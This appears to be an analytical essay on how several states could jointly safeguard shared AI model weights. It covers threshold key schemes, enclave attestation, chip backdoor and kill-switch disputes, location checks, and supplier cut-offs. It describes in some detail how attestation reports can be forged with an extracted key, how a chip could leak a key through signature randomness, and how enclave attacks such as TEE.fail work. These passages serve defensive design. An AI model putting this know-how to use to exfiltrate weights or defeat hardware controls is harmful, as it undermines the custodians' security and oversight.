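Signal's code documentation, *SecureValueRecovery2*, explains that an attacker would have to break all three technologies. Recovery takes 365 milliseconds and costs Signal a quarter of a cent per user each year. Connell and colleagues report that Signal had already rolled out part of the system to millions of people. A mixed design can therefore be cheap and practical at scale, at least for small secrets.

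The design relies on flaws in different enclaves appearing at different times, so that Signal can fix one before an attacker finds the next. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia* (2025) shows how this could fail, reporting attacks that work on both Intel and AMD enclaves. Both companies chose to have their processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so someone who taps the connection to the memory can recognise repeated values. Bellare and his co-authors' deterministic method avoids this problem because the message number changes every time.

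The attacker needs physical access, and Intel and AMD do not claim that their enclaves can withstand physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a cryptography forum, notes that an enclave's attestation, its signed statement about the software it runs, does not show who has custody of the machine. Signal has some protection because its enclaves are in three companies' buildings. An AI partnership would have less protection if one state hosted all the machines.

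All three enclave makers and all three cloud companies are American. This arrangement may be reasonable protection against hackers and dishonest employees, but it would not satisfy a foreign government worried about an American order to all of them. Recovery also needs all three enclaves, so one company could block it, although users who still have their phones can make a new backup.

### NIST's threshold project

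Partners who wanted to build a mixed system could soon have more published methods to choose from. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026) invited teams to submit designs with open-source code and test results. The call covers joint key generation, signing and decryption, as well as threshold AES, which would let devices encrypt or decrypt data while the AES key stayed divided. Threshold AES is much slower than ordinary AES, so it might suit short secrets better than whole weight files.

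Brandão and Peralta also warn that a future quantum computer could recover a jointly generated AES key if each party commits to its part by publishing an elliptic-curve point, as in Myst. The computer could work backwards from the points, even though experts expect AES-256 itself to withstand quantum computers. Partners creating an AES key should instead commit with hashes of their random numbers and keep the numbers themselves secret.

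Teams must prove that critical properties, above all the secrecy of the key, hold even when some parties actively break the rules, such as when a rigged device sends false messages. This protection applies only while the number of rigged devices stays below the limit. If a team does not consider availability critical, its design may let a dishonest party stop the process. AI partners could not accept that for decryption, so they would have to read each design's stated limits carefully.

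The call requires only a technical argument, not a proof, that a scheme resists attackers who choose which parties to corrupt as they go along. A manufacturer with dormant back doors in several devices could be such an attacker, activating the most useful ones later. *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes how such an attacker might forge signatures in several schemes, including FROST, which is among the designs submitted to NIST. The attack works only if a certain mathematical search problem is easy, which nobody has shown.

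Five states have little reason to worry about this attack. An attacker who can corrupt two of five devices has only ten possible pairs to choose from, so a guess made in advance would be right one time in ten. If a scheme is secure against an attacker who must choose the pair in advance, waiting to choose can therefore raise the chance of success at most tenfold. With hundreds of devices, there are too many combinations for this reasoning to give a useful guarantee.

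By mid-October 2026, teams had presented previews in three rounds and NIST had listed 60 entries, but it had not yet confirmed the deadlines for complete submissions. NIST plans to publish an analysis of the designs. This analysis may lead to recommendations but will not itself create a standard.

NIST's call allows rules more complicated than a simple threshold, so a team could propose one that counts manufacturers as well as members. But the required security analysis covers the method as written, and comments on safe deployment are optional. A design could therefore meet all of NIST's requirements even if the partners' five devices all came from one factory.

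## Nvidia: the foreign chips on which shared weights would run

Even a perfect HSM protects the weights only until they reach the chips that run the model, because computing on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a large model. Most of the world's leading AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company. If those chips leaked the weights or stopped working, careful custody of the key would achieve little.

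If the weights take up two terabytes, a chip leaking them through a hidden channel at a million bits a second would need about six months. But if the chip also handled the 256-bit key, it could leak the key almost instantly, and a state that already had the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. The partners could limit the damage by encrypting each data centre's copy with a different temporary key, though this wouldn't help if the chips stopped working.

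### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, to comply with American export restrictions. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip.

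Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement contains no test results and does not describe how a back door would work.

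Chinese state media added little evidence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said that hardware back doors could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. Tech Edition (2025) reports that the account cited an American surveillance initiative from 1992 and a bill proposed in May 2025. The initiative and the bill are evidence that some American officials have wanted such controls, but not that the H20 contained any.

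Nvidia denied that anyone could remotely access or control its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and cites the failure of the Clipper chip. Juniper's experience supports this argument. However, a company's denial is weak evidence, since Crypto AG also denied the accusations against it. *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. These would be hard to provide because Nvidia's AI chips have much smaller structures than the 28-nanometre chip in which inspectors missed some alterations.

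Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese chips for sensitive work. American officials had said publicly that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, which makes competing chips.

### What China bought afterwards

The United States later let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed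 chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product. These buyers apparently worried more about a shortage of computing power than about back doors.

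AsiaOne attributes Beijing's limits to concern about depending on American technology. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy some H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. This makes sense even if the H200 has no back door, because losing foreign training chips delays a country's next model, while losing the chips that run its existing models stops services at once. Partners in an AI project could similarly keep a reserve of chips from another country to run the shared model, though these would probably be slower.

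### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, first planned a bill that would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and others introduced in May 2025, focuses on locating chips. Its supporters want to catch smugglers, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the Commerce Department's enforcement bureau lacks the resources to do this by following supply chains.

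One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. However, someone who has extracted the chip's signing key can reply from a computer near the server while the chip is elsewhere.

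Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, says the check is accurate to about 50 miles and can be added with a software update. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best. Neither is precise enough to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and a chip's location does not show who is using it.

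The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The requirement applies to chips exported "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so as worded it would cover allies' data centres too. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of signals.

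The American semiconductor industry's trade association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could comply, but he had nothing in writing.

By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval congressional leaders needed, but Congress had not yet voted on the package. Beijing had objected to the plan in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow,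 2026).

### Declared controls and secret ones

The Center for AI Safety argues that location software would not be a back door, because it would be documented and the chip's owner would control it. This distinction is useful because a state has to know about a control before it can test it, negotiate over it or buy something else to avoid it. The weakness in Dual_EC, for example, was secret until researchers noticed it.

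But a supplier can expand a declared control after the sale. In its denial, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user". Its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of chips, was optional when the company introduced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software. The American government uses the records in audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

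The Center also says that the Chip Security Act prohibits kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process", which would not rule out disabling chips through a legal procedure. Either way, a later law could change the rule.

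A declared control can also conceal a secret one. A chip that regularly sends signed replies to a foreign server could hide bits of a key in the random part of each signature. Partners could avoid this by running the location server themselves and passing on only the result.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of the computer, like the enclaves Signal uses, and attestation lets outsiders check the program before they send it any secrets. In simplified form, partners would release the key to the weights as follows:

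1. At the factory, each chip gets a private key that should never leave it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the chip calculates hashes of its firmware and of the program that will run the model.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys inside the protected area.
4. The partners' key server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip signs a report containing this number, the hashes and the temporary public key.
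5. The server checks the signature and the maker's certificate, confirms that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the approved program can decrypt it.

In a real system, the main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, and the Nvidia chips each produce a report, so the partners depend on at least two makers being honest.

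Anyone who has a private key with a valid certificate can forge a report without a chip. The forger creates the temporary keys on an ordinary laptop, copies in the approved hashes, adds the server's random number and signs the report. The report passes the server's checks, so the server sends the key for the weights to the laptop.

The supplying state could get such a key by giving the maker an order, and it has other ways to misuse the maker's role:

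| Order to the maker | What happens | Partial defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify a key that an intelligence service created | The service can pose as a genuine chip | Accept only chips that the partners registered at installation |
| Hand over the private key of a registered chip | The service can pose as that chip | Buy chips that generate their own keys, if the partners can verify that they do |
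| Sign rigged firmware and list its hash as approved | A genuine chip leaks the weights | Keep a separate list of hashes, from firmware the partners have compiled |
| Withdraw a sound chip's certificate | The key server rejects the chip | Let the partners decide which withdrawals to accept |

No public evidence shows that the United States has given a chip maker any of these orders.

Attestation by American chips therefore protects the United States better than it protects its partners. If Japan hosted the model, American officials could use attestation to check that the Japanese operators were not copying the weights. If an American data centre hosted it, Japan would have to rely on American companies to reveal misconduct by their own government. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's data centres would be American.

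### Attacks by whoever has the machine

A host state may be able to forge attestation reports without the chipmaker's help. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, one of the memory-tapping attacks that threaten enclaves like Signal's. Using equipment worth less than $1,000, they recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which let them make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, because it relies on the main processor.

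The attackers needed physical access to the server and administrator control over its software. Those conditions rule out most criminals, but a state that hosts a data centre meets both.

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the German centre CISPA described in January 2026, needed no probe. An attacker who controlled the host's software could use it to interfere with programs inside AMD's protected area, and in one demonstration the researchers recovered a private key. AMD supplied a fix, but owners of affected processors depended on the company for it.

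Partners can make both kinds of attack harder by putting their own guards and cameras around the machines and sharing control of the host's software. They would then rely on people as well as attestation, much as the witnesses at a root-key ceremony do.

### Chips that several states could trust

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration of leasing a model to someone who might steal it. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, built the demonstration with the start-up Mithril Security. The borrower runs the model on its own computers, inside an Intel enclave that hides the weights. The owner can measure how much the borrower uses the model and has an off switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute suggests that the United States could lease models to allies this way and that the allies' data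 would stay confidential.

The demonstration used ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI. The institute acknowledges that the system was not ready for use, partly because of known attacks on the hardware. The design also requires both sides to trust Intel. An ally would have to believe that an American manufacturer had not given the American government a way to read the ally's data. Even then, the ally would lose the model whenever the owner used the off switch. A joint project could put the switch under a threshold scheme.

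Petrie, Aarne and colleagues designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) for states with less reason to trust one another. Their 2025 proposal puts an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which checks how the chip is used and can block work that breaks agreed rules. For a project like Forethought's, one rule could let the chip run the shared weights only with signed approval from six of the nine members. The design would be open source, and the states could update the rules.

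States would not have to trust the maker's account of the design, and the guarantee processor should be much simpler to inspect than the AI chip. But they would still need to know that the factory had followed the published design and that nobody could open the enclosure without leaving evidence. The members would also have to share the power to sign updates to the guarantee processor, because whoever holds that power can change the rules. If all traffic passes through the guarantee processor, it can block many ways for a rigged AI chip to send out the weights, but it cannot make the chip run if the chip's maker has disabled it.

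### Cutting off partners without a back door

AI chips depend on their maker long after delivery, so a supplying state may not need a hidden switch. It could stop the maker from providing something the partners need.

| What the maker withholds | When the partners would notice | What they could prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation that certificates are valid | Perhaps within days | Their own key server, with rules for accepting old certificates |
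| Security updates | After someone finds a serious flaw | Isolated data centres and the right to repair the firmware |
| Spare parts | Over months or years | A stockpile |
| New chips | When they need more capacity or a newer generation | A second supplier |

Certificates could cause the quickest failure. They expire, and a cautious key server also requires recent confirmation that the maker has not withdrawn them. If the maker stops providing this confirmation, the server may refuse to release the key to the weights even though every chip works. The partners could set their server to accept old certificates, but it would then not be notified of chips with stolen keys.

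Losing spare parts would do damage more slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the partners had no replacements, about 81% would still be working after four years. But by then the partners' competitors would probably have much faster chips.

Export rules can also affect chips that a customer already has. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The same rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). As with the withdrawal of Anthropic's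 models in June, the government did not need a back door because it could act through a company that had to obey.

The MATCH Act, which was attached to the defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, would extend American control to repairs. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on advanced chips, would need American permission to service restricted equipment in China. The bill is aimed at China, but it shows that the United States is willing to apply pressure by restricting maintenance, even when an ally's company provides it.

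Some partners could retaliate. Nvidia's chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on memory from South Korea, and both countries would be founding members under Forethought's plan. If they stopped supplies, American chip production would suffer, but chips already in American data centres would keep running. The United States could therefore hold out for some time, while partners whose key server had started rejecting their chips might lose the model within days.
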